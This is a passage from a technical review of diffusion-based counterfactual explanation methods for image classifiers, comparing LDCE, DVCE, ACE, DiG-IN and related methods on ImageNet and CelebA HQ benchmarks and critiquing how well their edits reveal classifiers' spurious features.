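LDCE-cls and LDCE-txt run the same loop, but LDCE-cls receives the target class as an ImageNet label and LDCE-txt receives it as a phrase. Schrodi and colleagues tested both on the same task, and theirs is the most direct comparison available of a fixed label with a text prompt. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a standard ResNet-50 as the target classifier. They drew each target class from the four classes nearest the original in WordNet, and ran both versions with and without the consensus filter. The table gives their published results, along with those for the earlier method DVCE.

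| Method | FID | sFID | Precision | Recall | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-cls | 14.03 | 19.25 | 81.7% | 94.6% | 83.1% |
| LDCE-txt | 21.0 | 26.5 | 79.2% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| LDCE-cls without filter | 21.7 | 27.1 | 78.9% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| LDCE-txt without filter | 38.0 | 44.2 | 77.9% | 82.4% | 98.5% |
| DVCE | 15.1 | 21.1 | 74.1% | 85.1% | 99.6% |

Precision is the share of counterfactual images that lie close to real photographs in the feature space of a separate network, DINOv2. Recall is the share of real photographs that lie close to counterfactual images, so it falls if a method produces only a narrow range of images.

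With the filter on, the class label gives more realistic images on all four measures. The prompt gives slightly more flips, about 130 more in 10,000 images. The filter lowers the flip rate by a similar amount in both versions, 15.3 percentage points for LDCE-cls and 14.1 for LDCE-txt.

Some of the lost flips may have been adversarial, and losing those would improve the explanations. Schrodi and colleagues did not test whether flips carry over to a second network, as Bender and colleagues did for other methods. They ran a smaller check on two counterfactual images, putting the original photograph back one 64-pixel square at a time and recording how much the target class's score changed. The squares that changed the score most matched the visible edits.

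### Why the gap is not the price of using words

The label and the prompt act almost entirely through the filter, so without it both generators work almost unconditionally. Their FIDs still differ by 16 points in the runs without the filter, more than twice the 7-point gap with it on. The difference between a label and a phrase can hardly explain the larger gap, so most of it must come from the generators and their settings.

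The class-conditional generator was trained on ImageNet, which also supplies the real photographs for FID. Even with an empty prompt, miniSD probably makes edited photographs look more like the attractive web images in its training data, which would raise FID whatever the target class.

LDCE-cls also uses a latent that divides the picture into four times as many patches as LDCE-txt's, so it can keep or drop the classifier's gradient in finer detail.

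The hand-tuned weights also favour different kinds of edit. In LDCE-cls the classifier weight is 7.7 times the distance weight, against 3.3 times in LDCE-txt, so the text version pulls harder towards the original photograph. This fits the distances that Schrodi and colleagues measured in an autoencoder's latent space, which average 31 for LDCE-txt and 36 for LDCE-cls. (For LDCE-txt without the filter, the published table has 42 for this distance and 31 for the ordinary pixel distance. Those two numbers look transposed, since every other LDCE row has the smaller one first.)

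The two versions differ in so many ways that a gap of 1.3 points in the flip rate is weak evidence about the effect of using text prompts. The choice of target class alone can change the flip rate far more. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) re-ran LDCE with the class-conditional generator on 1,000 ImageNet images and three other types of classifier. With WordNet targets, the flip rates were 83% to 85%, close to the original result. It then took each image's target from the reference photograph with the most similar internal representation in the classifier, among those that the classifier labelled differently. Using that photograph's label as the target raised the flip rates to between 91% and 96%.

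Isolating the effect of the words would require changing only the condition and keeping the generator and all settings the same. For example, one could run miniSD once with the prompt "a photo of a golf ball" and once with a vector learned from ImageNet's golf-ball photographs. Schrodi and colleagues did not run this test.

The comparison with DVCE differs between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint gives DVCE an FID of 23.94, an sFID of 28.99 and a flip rate of 84.0%, so LDCE-txt appears more realistic and about equally successful. In the published paper, DVCE scores better than LDCE-txt on all three measures, while the LDCE figures are unchanged. The average pixel distance between DVCE's images and the originals also rose from 24 to 38, which suggests that the later run used settings that allow larger edits. However, DVCE also uses a second classifier, so its high flip rate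 is not straightforward evidence of better explanations.

### Three pairs of animals, with ACE as the baseline

A smaller ImageNet test compares both versions with ACE, a method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) built around an ordinary adversarial attack. ACE adds some noise to the photograph, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the target classifier. The attack then changes the photograph to raise the target class's score, using gradients computed through the whole denoising process. Denoising removes fine noise, so only changes that survive it can affect the classifier. Finally, ACE marks the regions that changed most, regenerates them, and restores the original everywhere else. Its ℓ1 version penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes and tends to make sparser edits than the ℓ2 version, which penalises squared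 changes.

Jeanneret and colleagues chose three pairs of ImageNet classes and edited photographs of each class in a pair into the other. The target classifier is again a ResNet-50. The LDCE figures below come from the published paper.

| Pair | Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra – sorrel horse | ACE ℓ1 | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47% |
| | ACE ℓ2 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81% |
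| | LDCE-cls | 93.6 | 113.8 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88% |
| | LDCE-txt | 98.1 | 121.7 | 0.71 | −0.21 | 81% |
| Cheetah – cougar | ACE ℓ1 | 70.2 | 100.5 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 77% |
| | ACE ℓ2 | 74.1 | 102.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 95% |
| | LDCE-cls | 71.0 | 91.8 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 100% |
| | LDCE-txt | 89.4 | 110.8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 98% |
| Egyptian – Persian cat | ACE ℓ1 | 93.6 | 156.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 85% |
| | ACE ℓ2 | 107.3 | 160.4 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 97% |
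| | LDCE-cls | 102.3 | 140.0 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 99% |
| | LDCE-txt | 121.0 | 161.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 99% |

LDCE-cls has lower FID and sFID than LDCE-txt on every pair, and it flips at least as many images. LDCE-txt's small lead in flips on the 10,000 images therefore does not recur here.

The table in Schrodi and colleagues' paper does not support, for LDCE-txt, their claim that both versions beat ACE on every metric except FID. The sFID of LDCE-txt is worse than that of both ACE versions on the big cats and the domestic cats, and worse than that of ACE ℓ2 on zebras. The ranking also depends on the disputed reading of S3. If lower S3 values are better, LDCE-txt has average ranks of 2.5, 2.6 and 2.3 among the four methods. If higher values are better, its average ranks are 3.1, 3.2 and 2.9, and it comes last on all three pairs. LDCE-cls ranks first or second under either reading.

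The preprint reports different realism scores for zebras, with an FID of 82.4 for LDCE-txt and 84.2 for LDCE-cls, and an sFID of 107.2 for both. In the published version, the scores are higher for both methods and LDCE-txt does worse than LDCE-cls. S3, COUT and the flip rates did not change, so Schrodi and colleagues probably recalculated the realism scores on the same images. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) reprints the preprint's numbers in its comparison.

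Their own method, RCSB, uses no target prompt. It selects the regions that most affect the classifier's current prediction and regenerates only those, guided by the classifier's gradient. On zebras and sorrels, changing regions that cover about 10% of the picture flipped 94.7% of the labels, with a COUT of 0.74. Both LDCE versions and both ACE versions have a negative COUT on this pair. The RCSB result suggests that ResNet-50's label can be flipped without repainting the whole animal, so the difficulty of the task may not explain these negative scores.

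A text-to-image model can also do better than LDCE-txt. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes ECED, which runs Stable Diffusion with a text embedding for the target class but edits only a region that matters for the original label. For ResNet-50, ECED reached flip rates of 98.5% to 100% on the three pairs, with FIDs between 44 and 63.

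However, FIDs from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods. On zebras and sorrels, Sobieski and colleagues report an FID of 33.1 for DVCE, while Luu and colleagues report 124.9 for DVCE with a different target classifier. FID also depends on the number of images. LDCE-cls had an FID of 14 on 10,000 images in the original study, but between 55 and 59 on 1,000 images with WordNet targets in the test by Motzkus and colleagues.

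### Portraits, with and without extra training

Only the text version works on the celebrity portraits of CelebA HQ, because "smiling" and "old" are not ImageNet classes. The target classifier in this test is a DenseNet-121, and the other methods compared all use generators trained on CelebA HQ. Schrodi and colleagues also ran LDCE-txt after adapting Stable Diffusion to the portraits with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

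| Method | Smile: FID | sFID | COUT | Flip rate | Age: FID | sFID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.65 | 97.0% | 18.7 | 27.8 | 0.56 | 97.0% |
| ACE ℓ1 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 0.55 | 95.0% | 5.3 | 21.7 | 0.40 | 95.0% |
| ACE ℓ1, no pixels restored | 26.1 | 36.8 | 0.47 | 95.7% | 24.6 | 38.0 | 0.46 | 98.7% |
| LDCE-txt | 13.3 | 25.5 | 0.61 | 93.0% | 13.9 | 25.3 | 0.58 | 98.2% |
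| LDCE-txt with LoRA | 12.1 | 23.7 | 0.63 | 93.4% | 12.8 | 24.4 | 0.57 | 97.9% |

ACE scores better on realism because it restores original pixels. When ACE omits that step, LDCE-txt has clearly better FID and sFID, although its generator was not specially trained on these portraits.

The two LDCE rows come closest in the paper to a controlled test of how training data affects the results, since both use the same text prompts and basic generator. Adapting the generator with LoRA lowers FID by just over one point and hardly changes the flip rates. For portraits, a general text-to-image model therefore seems to do almost as well without training on the classifier's data. Web collections contain many faces, so this may not hold for less common subjects. LoRA is also a light form of training, and a generator trained on portraits from the start might gain more.

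The portrait results also changed between versions. In the preprint, LDCE-txt had a COUT of 0.34 for smiles and 0.33 for age, below both standard ACE versions on each attribute. The published values, 0.61 and 0.58, are above both. The published version's looser filter keeps more of the classifier's gradient, which may be why the changed pixels affect the classifier's output more strongly.

LDCE-txt tended to add glasses when it made a face older and remove them when it made a face younger. To check whether DenseNet-121 used glasses to judge age, Schrodi and colleagues edited 100 other portraits with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written editing instructions. Adding glasses to young people shifted the classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from old people shifted it by 8.7% towards "young". The classifier therefore uses glasses as a spurious feature.

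ACE's sparser edits can be informative too, although Schrodi and colleagues complain that they barely change the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed from these edits that the smile classifier responded to high cheekbones. They then photographed an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, and the classifier labelled the picture as smiling.

### Classes outside ImageNet

The practical advantage of text prompts is that LDCE-txt can target any class that has a name and that Stable Diffusion can draw. It can also be used when privacy rules restrict access to the classifier's training data. However, Schrodi and colleagues tuned the filter and weights separately for each collection. They describe this tuning as quick, but Motzkus and colleagues write that getting the best results takes an exhaustive search.

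The only evidence for pets and flowers is example images. Schrodi and colleagues show 24 edits of pets and 24 of flowers, including a Birman cat changed into an American pit bull and a moon orchid changed into a rose. They report the accuracy of the two classifiers (92.8% for flowers and slightly lower for pets), but no flip rate, FID or other score for the counterfactual images. Motzkus and colleagues also give only example images for pets and flowers. The images show that LDCE-txt can produce plausible edits of breeds and flowers, but not how often it does.

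A generator trained on different data from the classifier may also prevent a user from finding some of the classifier's shortcuts. Motzkus and colleagues point out that a class-conditional generator and a classifier both trained on ImageNet may have learned the same shortcuts. If ImageNet's golf balls usually lie on short grass, both models may associate the grass with the label, and the filter in LDCE-cls would then keep the classifier's change to the grass. LDCE-txt would remove that change if Stable Diffusion had not learned the same association.

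LDCE-txt can nevertheless expose some of ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet. Schrodi and colleagues used it to edit misclassified photographs until the classifier gave the correct label. ResNet-50 had labelled a young bald eagle as a kite, and the edit gave the bird the white head of an adult. Other edits suggested that the classifier confused painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. To check, they collected 50 new photographs of each kind from the internet and found error rates of 88%, 74% and 48%. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer with half of the new photographs reduced the errors on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%. They did not try the same edits with LDCE-cls, so it is unknown whether a class label would have revealed the same mistakes.

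### Failures and running time

Schrodi and colleagues describe several ways in which LDCE-txt fails on ImageNet, but they don't report how often these failures occur. Some images come out blurred, such as one of an African elephant being changed into an armadillo. People can end up with distorted bodies or faces even when the edit concerns something else, such as changing an acoustic guitar into an electric one. The method also has difficulty when the target class is far from the original one, such as when changing a birdhouse into an umbrella. These problems all get worse when the photograph contains several objects.

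Schrodi and colleagues attribute the blurring and distortion mostly to the diffusion model and expect better generators to help. For distant targets, they suggest a stronger classifier weight, a weaker distance weight or more diffusion steps, though these changes would make the edits larger or the running time longer.

Distorting the guitarist's face weakens the explanation as well as the picture, because a viewer can't tell whether the changed face helped to change the label. Sobieski and colleagues make this objection to unrestricted edits in general. In their example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul by changing the bird's head and feathers, but it also alters the branch and a copyright caption. They therefore choose in advance which part of the picture may change.

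LDCE-txt is relatively fast for a method of this kind. On the same RTX 3090 graphics card, using the largest batch that fitted in memory, Schrodi and colleagues measured 39 seconds per image for LDCE-txt, about 53 for DVCE and 184 for ACE. At 39 seconds each, 10,000 images take about four and a half days on one card. They give no time for LDCE-cls, so how replacing a label with a prompt affects the running time is unknown. Luu and colleagues report about 150 seconds per image for ECED on a faster A100 card, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE. The ACE and DVCE figures match the RTX 3090 measurements, so ECED's apparent advantage over ACE may come from the hardware.

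## DVCE and LDCE: does the image show the classifier or its helper?

An ordinary classifier's gradient is too noisy to edit a photograph by itself, so DVCE and LDCE both use a helper, a second model that shapes the edit. LDCE-txt uses Stable Diffusion, conditioned on the target prompt. DVCE (Augustin, Boreiko et al., *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 2022) uses another image classifier. Schrodi and colleagues argue that DVCE's images mostly show what this second classifier has learned. A similar objection applies to LDCE-txt.

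### DVCE's cone projection

DVCE's helper is an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a classifier whose labels rarely change when someone makes tiny changes to the image. Its gradients tend to look like parts of objects instead of noise. It is also much less accurate than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, two of the classifiers that DVCE has helped to explain. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists its ImageNet accuracy as 57.9%, against 87.3% for Swin-L and 87.8% for ConvNeXt-L.

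At each step, DVCE computes the direction that raises the target class's score in each classifier. Let $v$ be this direction for the target classifier and $w$ the one for the helper, both with length one. DVCE then applies a cone projection to $w$:

$$P(w) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } \angle(v,w) \le 30^\circ,\\ \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad u = \cos 30^\circ\; v + \sin 30^\circ\; \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}.$$

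Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. The directions within 30 degrees of $v$ form a cone, and the formula tilts the helper's gradient onto its edge. DVCE rescales the result to length one, then guides a diffusion model with it and a term that keeps the image close to the original.

In the LDCE preprint, Schrodi and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients for 100 images at 100 steps each. The angle was more than 60 degrees in 97.73% of the pairs, so DVCE tilts the helper's gradient almost every time. These large angles don't show which classifier determines the picture, because a noisy gradient would produce them too. Unrelated directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are nearly always within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular. The remaining 2.27% of pairs are much too closely aligned to be chance, so the two classifiers' gradients do sometimes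 agree.

For perpendicular gradients, the tilted direction is $0.87v + 0.5w$. The target classifier contributes the larger part, but the helper's part may still be easier to see. Suppose, as an extreme case, that $v$ is independent random noise at each of DVCE's 100 steps, while $w$ always points the same way. With equal steps, the noise would add up to a length of about $0.87 \times \sqrt{100}$, or 8.7, and the helper's contribution to $0.5 \times 100$, or 50. A real classifier's gradient is not pure noise, but the example shows how the helper could account for most of the change to the image despite its smaller share of each step.

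### Whose features a DVCE image shows

Schrodi and colleagues also ran DVCE with the robust classifier but without the target classifier. In their eight published examples, including a bulbul edited into a goldfinch and a rooster into an ostrich, the results look much like those of the full method. They conclude that a viewer can't attribute the changes to the target classifier. Motzkus and colleagues repeat the objection. The evidence is a selection of images without a similarity score, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

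The published LDCE paper contains similar evidence. Its comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs includes SVCE, an older method that generates images with a robust ResNet-50 and doesn't use the target classifier. Schrodi and colleagues report a flip rate of 83.8% for SVCE, almost the same as the 84.4% for LDCE-txt. If that rate refers to the ordinary ResNet-50, as the table's description suggests, SVCE flipped most of the labels without any information from the classifier under study. Any classifier that recognises goldfinches should correctly label a good picture of one, however the picture was made. A flip is therefore weak evidence about whether the features in the picture come from the target classifier or from the helper.

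Augustin and colleagues used a helper because guiding the diffusion model with a Swin transformer alone caused hardly any visible change, even when they averaged the transformer's gradient over altered copies of the image. In one example, the Swin transformer gave a nearly unchanged photograph of a ladybug a 99% probability of being a weevil. With the cone projection, the probability was also 99%, but a person could see a weevil in the image.

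They also point out that the tilted gradient always raises the target classifier's score, at least for a small step, because $u$ has a component of 0.87 along $v$. (The formula as printed fails to do this when the gradients are more than 120 degrees apart, because $\langle u,w\rangle$ is then negative.) But the same would hold for almost any helper. If $w$ were a direction that drew a top hat, tilting it towards $v$ would also produce a direction that raises the score for "weevil". The visible change would be the hat, but an imperceptible change along $v$ would flip the label.

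A better argument comes from comparing three classifiers. Augustin and colleagues edited the same photographs for a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, with the same helper and random seed, so any difference between the edits must come from the target classifier. Similarities are harder to interpret. When the edits turned a mosque into a stupa or a church, all three mainly changed the roof and towers. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these are the most prominent features for all three classifiers, but they could equally be the most prominent features for the shared helper.

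The paper's only evidence about the helper is its example images. Its user study and quantitative comparison both used the robust ResNet-50 as the target classifier, so DVCE needed no cone projection, and the results do not establish whether the image shows the classifier or its helper when the two differ.

Augustin and colleagues wanted all class features to come from the classifier, so they chose a diffusion model that takes no class label. They criticise an earlier method for using a conditional generator, which might introduce a bias. Their own robust helper does not meet this standard, because it learned the same thousand class labels, and neither does a text-to-image model with a target prompt. Augustin and colleagues suggest replacing the cone projection with another way of denoising the gradient. LDCE's filter is one such replacement. DiG-IN, whose developers later compared it with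 DVCE in a user study, uses a different approach.

### What the filter can hide

Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus filter can suppress part of the target classifier's signal, but they argue that, unlike DVCE's helper, it adds no features. In the preprint, they wrote that the filter "eliminates" confounding elements, but in the published paper they weakened this to "substantially diminishes".

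The filter can change the explanation even though every piece of gradient it passes comes from the target classifier. Suppose that ResNet-50 recognises golf balls partly by their dimples and partly by closely mown grass, and that the target prompt affects only the ball. The filter then removes most of the gradient for the grass, so the finished picture shows a dimpled ball on the original lawn, and the label changes to "golf ball". A viewer looking for spurious features would correctly conclude that dimples matter, but would not learn about the grass, which is the spurious one.

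If the classifier relies mostly on the grass, the label may not change. Some of the flips that LDCE-txt loses when it uses the filter may be such cases, while others may be adversarial changes that should be removed. Inspecting the photographs that flip only without the filter would help distinguish the two, but Schrodi and colleagues do not report doing so.

They address the suppression problem by varying the random seed, since a feature that the filter removes from one counterfactual image may remain in another. They show results from five seeds for each of five photographs, and the edits differ. Whether this helps with the grass depends on how the prompt affects the background.

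If "a photo of a golf ball" has no steady effect on a grass patch, the prompt direction there may vary almost at random. A steady push from the classifier towards mown grass would then fall within 50 degrees of the prompt direction in about 12% of steps, or roughly 23 of the 191. That could leave a trace in some images, and more seeds would give more chances to see it. But the prompt might steadily favour something else, such as a dark, blurred background. If its direction stays more than 50 degrees from the classifier's, the filter removes the push towards grass at every step. A new seed changes the noise but not the prompt, so making 100 images instead of one would not reveal the feature.

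### Checking the explanations on other photographs

One way to test an explanation is to make a prediction from it about new photographs. Schrodi and colleagues did this with their photographs of young bald eagles, painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals, and ResNet-50 mislabelled between 48% and 88% of them.

These rates are good evidence that ResNet-50 has trouble with such objects, but weaker evidence about which features cause the trouble. A young bald eagle lacks the white head of an adult, but it also has mottled plumage and a dark beak, and the test doesn't show which of these differences leads to the errors. Error rates for ordinary photographs of eagles, spoons and sandals, collected in the same way, would have provided a baseline. It is also unclear how many other hypotheses Schrodi and colleagues tried.

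The repair used half of these photographs to retrain ResNet-50 and barely changed its accuracy on ImageNet. If the reductions in error on the other half are in percentage points, they correspond to ten, eight and four of 25 photographs. The repair shows that the finding was useful, but more pictures of young eagles would probably help no matter what caused the mistakes. There is also no comparison with retraining on ImageNet alone.

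The glasses experiment comes closer to testing a single feature. Schrodi and colleagues added or removed glasses in images of 50 young and 50 old faces and found that this moved the age classifier's output by about 8%. A shift of this size would rarely change a label on its own, so glasses are probably only part of what the classifier uses. InstructPix2Pix, which made the edits, is itself a text-guided diffusion model, and it may have aged the skin slightly while adding the glasses. Adding an object unrelated to age, such as a plain hat, would have been a useful control.

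None of these checks depends on where the hypothesis came from. Stable Diffusion could easily have supplied the white head, since captions containing "bald eagle" mostly accompany pictures of adults. It may also associate the word "old" with glasses. In the successful examples, then, the prompt and the classifier plausibly push toward the same features, and those are the features the filter keeps. The glasses test also appears only in the published paper, which uses a much looser filter for portraits.

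The checks can only test features that someone has seen in a counterfactual image, because nobody would have thought to collect photographs of a feature that never appeared. To measure how much LDCE-txt misses, a researcher has to know in advance what the classifier uses.

### Controls for the prompt and the classifier

One control is to change the prompt while keeping the classifier fixed. A researcher could use LDCE-txt to edit an image of a soccer ball until ResNet-50 classifies it as a golf ball, but give the filter the prompt "a photo of a teapot". If the ball still acquires dimples, they probably come from the classifier. If dimples appear only with the matching prompt, the prompt determines which of the classifier's features a viewer sees.

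An empty prompt is less useful as a separate test because LDCE already compares the target prompt with an empty one. If both are empty, their difference is zero and the angle is undefined. The nearest equivalent is LDCE without the filter. Schrodi and colleagues ran this to compare image quality, but the same pairs of images could show what the filter removes. Another control would replace the prompt direction with random vectors while letting the same number of patches through. This would separate the effect of the words from the effect of using less of the gradient.

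Another control keeps the prompt and randomises the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues devised for methods that mark the important parts of an input. The first replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, and the second trains the classifier on shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same in either case does not depend on what the classifier has learned. The same source notes that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient.

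*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) applied the first check to counterfactuals. It randomised a chest X-ray classifier layer by layer and compared the maps of important regions before and after. The map from its own counterfactual method, which uses an autoencoder instead of a diffusion model, changed faster than those from the other methods. But a fast change is not always a good sign. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy explanation can score well because it adds randomness. Randomising only the top layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful explanation should keep some similarity. For a diffusion method, the random seed has to stay fixed, or the images will differ even if the classifier has no effect.

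Väth and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet in a large test of DVCE. With the robust helper and cone projection in place, the untrained network assigned the target label to none of the counterfactual images made for it, while the flip rate for the trained AlexNet was 99%. The flip rate cannot show whether the classifier or the helper shaped the images, because an untrained network is likely to misclassify even a perfect picture of a leopard, while a trained one will recognise it. These results would therefore occur even if the helper had drawn the entire leopard. A better test is whether other classifiers, or people, recognise a leopard in the images made for the untrained network. Väth and colleagues define a suitable measure, the share of images that a committee of other classifiers assigns to the target class.

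Running LDCE-txt with an untrained classifier would be a hard test of the method, because the filter can turn even random gradients into steady guidance towards the prompt. If the result showed a recognisable golf ball, it would have to come from the prompt and the diffusion model.

The diffusion model's own image prior may also cause some of the changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises this concern about generative methods in general and proposes a method without a generator. Running LDCE with the same seed but no classifier guidance would show which changes come from adding and removing noise.

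### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

The most direct control is to give a classifier a known spurious feature and check whether the explanations reveal it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides a successful example, in which an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls this a "false" counterfactual because the person is still not smiling, but the edit lets the user see that the classifier may rely on the watermark.

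In their June 2025 paper on desiderata for counterfactual explainers, Bender and colleagues ran this control on four diffusion-based methods. The first dataset is the one with copyright tags on smiling faces. The second, called Square, contains synthetic images whose correct label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness is correlated with it and easier to learn. In the third, all malignant tissue samples come from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

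Bender and colleagues measured how useful the explanations were by trying to repair the classifier with them. A simulated user who knows the correct features inspects the counterfactual images and corrects the training data, and the classifier is then retrained. The gain is the share of the classifier's previous errors that disappear on test data without the planted correlation. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 91%, the gain is 70%. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

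| Planted feature | Method | Flip rate | Flips that carry over to a copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
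| Hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

A high flip rate doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. DiME flipped 93% of the tissue images, yet the classifier became slightly worse after the attempted repair. None of the four methods uses a target prompt, so a diffusion method can miss a planted feature even without one. A test of LDCE-txt would therefore need a version without the text filter as a baseline.

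SCE also has a helper, a smoother copy of the target classifier that supplies its gradients. Bender and colleagues train this copy to match the target's predictions, so it should inherit the target's shortcuts, whereas DVCE's robust classifier and Stable Diffusion learned theirs separately. SCE also checks each edit against the original classifier before accepting it. The smoothing could still remove some details, but this kind of helper seems less likely to replace the classifier's features with its own.

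Two further studies from the Berlin group continue this work. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) planted correlations that held for 98% of the training images. On the Square data, only 36% of SCE's attempts produced a flip that also carried over to a copy, compared with about 96% in the 2025 paper. This suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the test. SCE's gain was still 88.8%, while ACE and DiME gained nothing. The paper's new method, DiDAE, edits an image's representation in a model such as CLIP and then decodes it with a diffusion model. It gained 75.7% or 82.6%, depending on how it chose the directions to edit. None of these methods uses a target prompt.

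In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues extended DiDAE in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They did not run TIME, the text-based method of Jeanneret and colleagues, but used a diffusion autoencoder as a stand-in for it and two similar methods. They chose one stand-in because each of these methods finds only one edit direction per classifier, so all should do poorly on diversity. The substitution is reasonable for comparing diversity, but it doesn't test whether a text encoder changes which features appear.

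Their work does include an example of words describing an edit badly. They studied a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars and looked for directions in CLIP's image representation that flipped its decision. An automatic procedure named two of these directions "bin" and "travelling", but the edited images showed that both change the body of the car. The direction named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. Correcting for this spurious feature raised the classifier's average accuracy across groups of images from 96.4% to 97.2%.

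The copyright-tag dataset would suit a similar test of LDCE-txt. Nothing in the prompt "a photo of a smiling person" would lead Stable Diffusion to add a copyright tag, although the classifier relies on one. A researcher could edit the same portraits with the same seeds, once with the filter, once without it, and once with a prompt that mentions the tag. If the tag changed only in the last two runs, the ordinary prompt would have hidden the classifier's reliance on the tag.

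## DiG-IN: swapping the class name, then optimising the image

Augustin and colleagues at the University of Tübingen presented DiG-IN at the CVPR conference in 2024. It is a general framework for generating images that raise or lower some output of a classifier, including counterfactual images. DiG-IN uses the target prompt to generate a complete first version of the counterfactual before the target classifier has any influence, whereas LDCE uses its prompt only to decide which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. Unlike DVCE, from the same group, DiG-IN needs neither a robust helper classifier nor a diffusion model trained on the classifier's dataset.

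Because DDIM is deterministic, the starting latent, the text embedding and the embedding of the empty prompt together determine the finished image. DiG-IN relies on this to calculate how a small change to any of them would change the classifier's output. It runs the whole denoising process, gives the classifier the finished image, adjusts the inputs and repeats, whereas LDCE has to give the classifier a rough estimate of the clean image at every step.

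### Captioning and inverting the photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a dog at the beach and the target class is "cat". DiG-IN starts with the caption "an image of a dog", taking "dog" from the photograph's dataset label. OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, then adds only the background, "at the beach". Augustin and colleagues captioned fewer than 30 training images by hand to give it examples. They found that leaving the background out of the caption made the photograph harder to reproduce and could cause parts of the beach to attend to the word "dog", because no other word described them.

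The next step is to find inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph. Running DDIM backwards works well without a prompt, but each backward step introduces a slight error, and classifier-free guidance magnifies the accumulated error. The solution that DiG-IN uses is null-text inversion, from Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*. They first run DDIM backwards with a guidance scale of 1, which amplifies nothing, and record the latents $z_0^*, \dots, z_T^*$ along the way. They then denoise with the usual scale of 7.5. At each step they adjust the embedding of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, so that the next latent lands close to the recorded one:

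$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \bigl\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C) \bigr\|^2.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the latent reached so far and $C$ is the embedding of the caption. The inversion takes about a minute on an A100 graphics card and yields a starting latent and a separate "null" embedding for each step, which together reproduce the photograph almost exactly.

Mokady and colleagues also tried adjusting the caption's embedding. The reconstruction was comparable but hard to edit, because one or a few tokens often absorbed visual information about the particular photograph. If the token for "dog" also stores the colour of a towel behind the dog, replacing it will change the towel. Null-text inversion avoids this by leaving the caption's embedding unchanged. It reproduces a photograph even from a caption that belongs to a different one, so an accurate reconstruction is no evidence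 that the caption is right. For editing, however, the caption must mention whatever is to change.

The optimised null embedding also gives the prompt a new reference point. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) argues that this embedding is approximately the embedding of the caption itself. Using the caption directly therefore makes the optimisation unnecessary, and *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), the published version, reports a speed-up of more than 30 times with visually equivalent reconstructions. If the approximation holds, replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the guided noise prediction to

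$$\hat\epsilon \approx \epsilon_{\text{dog}} + \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{cat}} - \epsilon_{\text{dog}}),$$

where the subscripts stand for the two captions. The guidance then leads from a dog at the beach towards a cat at the beach. LDCE compares its prompt with an empty one, so its direction can include features that the original and target classes share. DiG-IN's first version should contain fewer of these, at least before the optimisation changes the embeddings.

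### Replacing the name and keeping the layout

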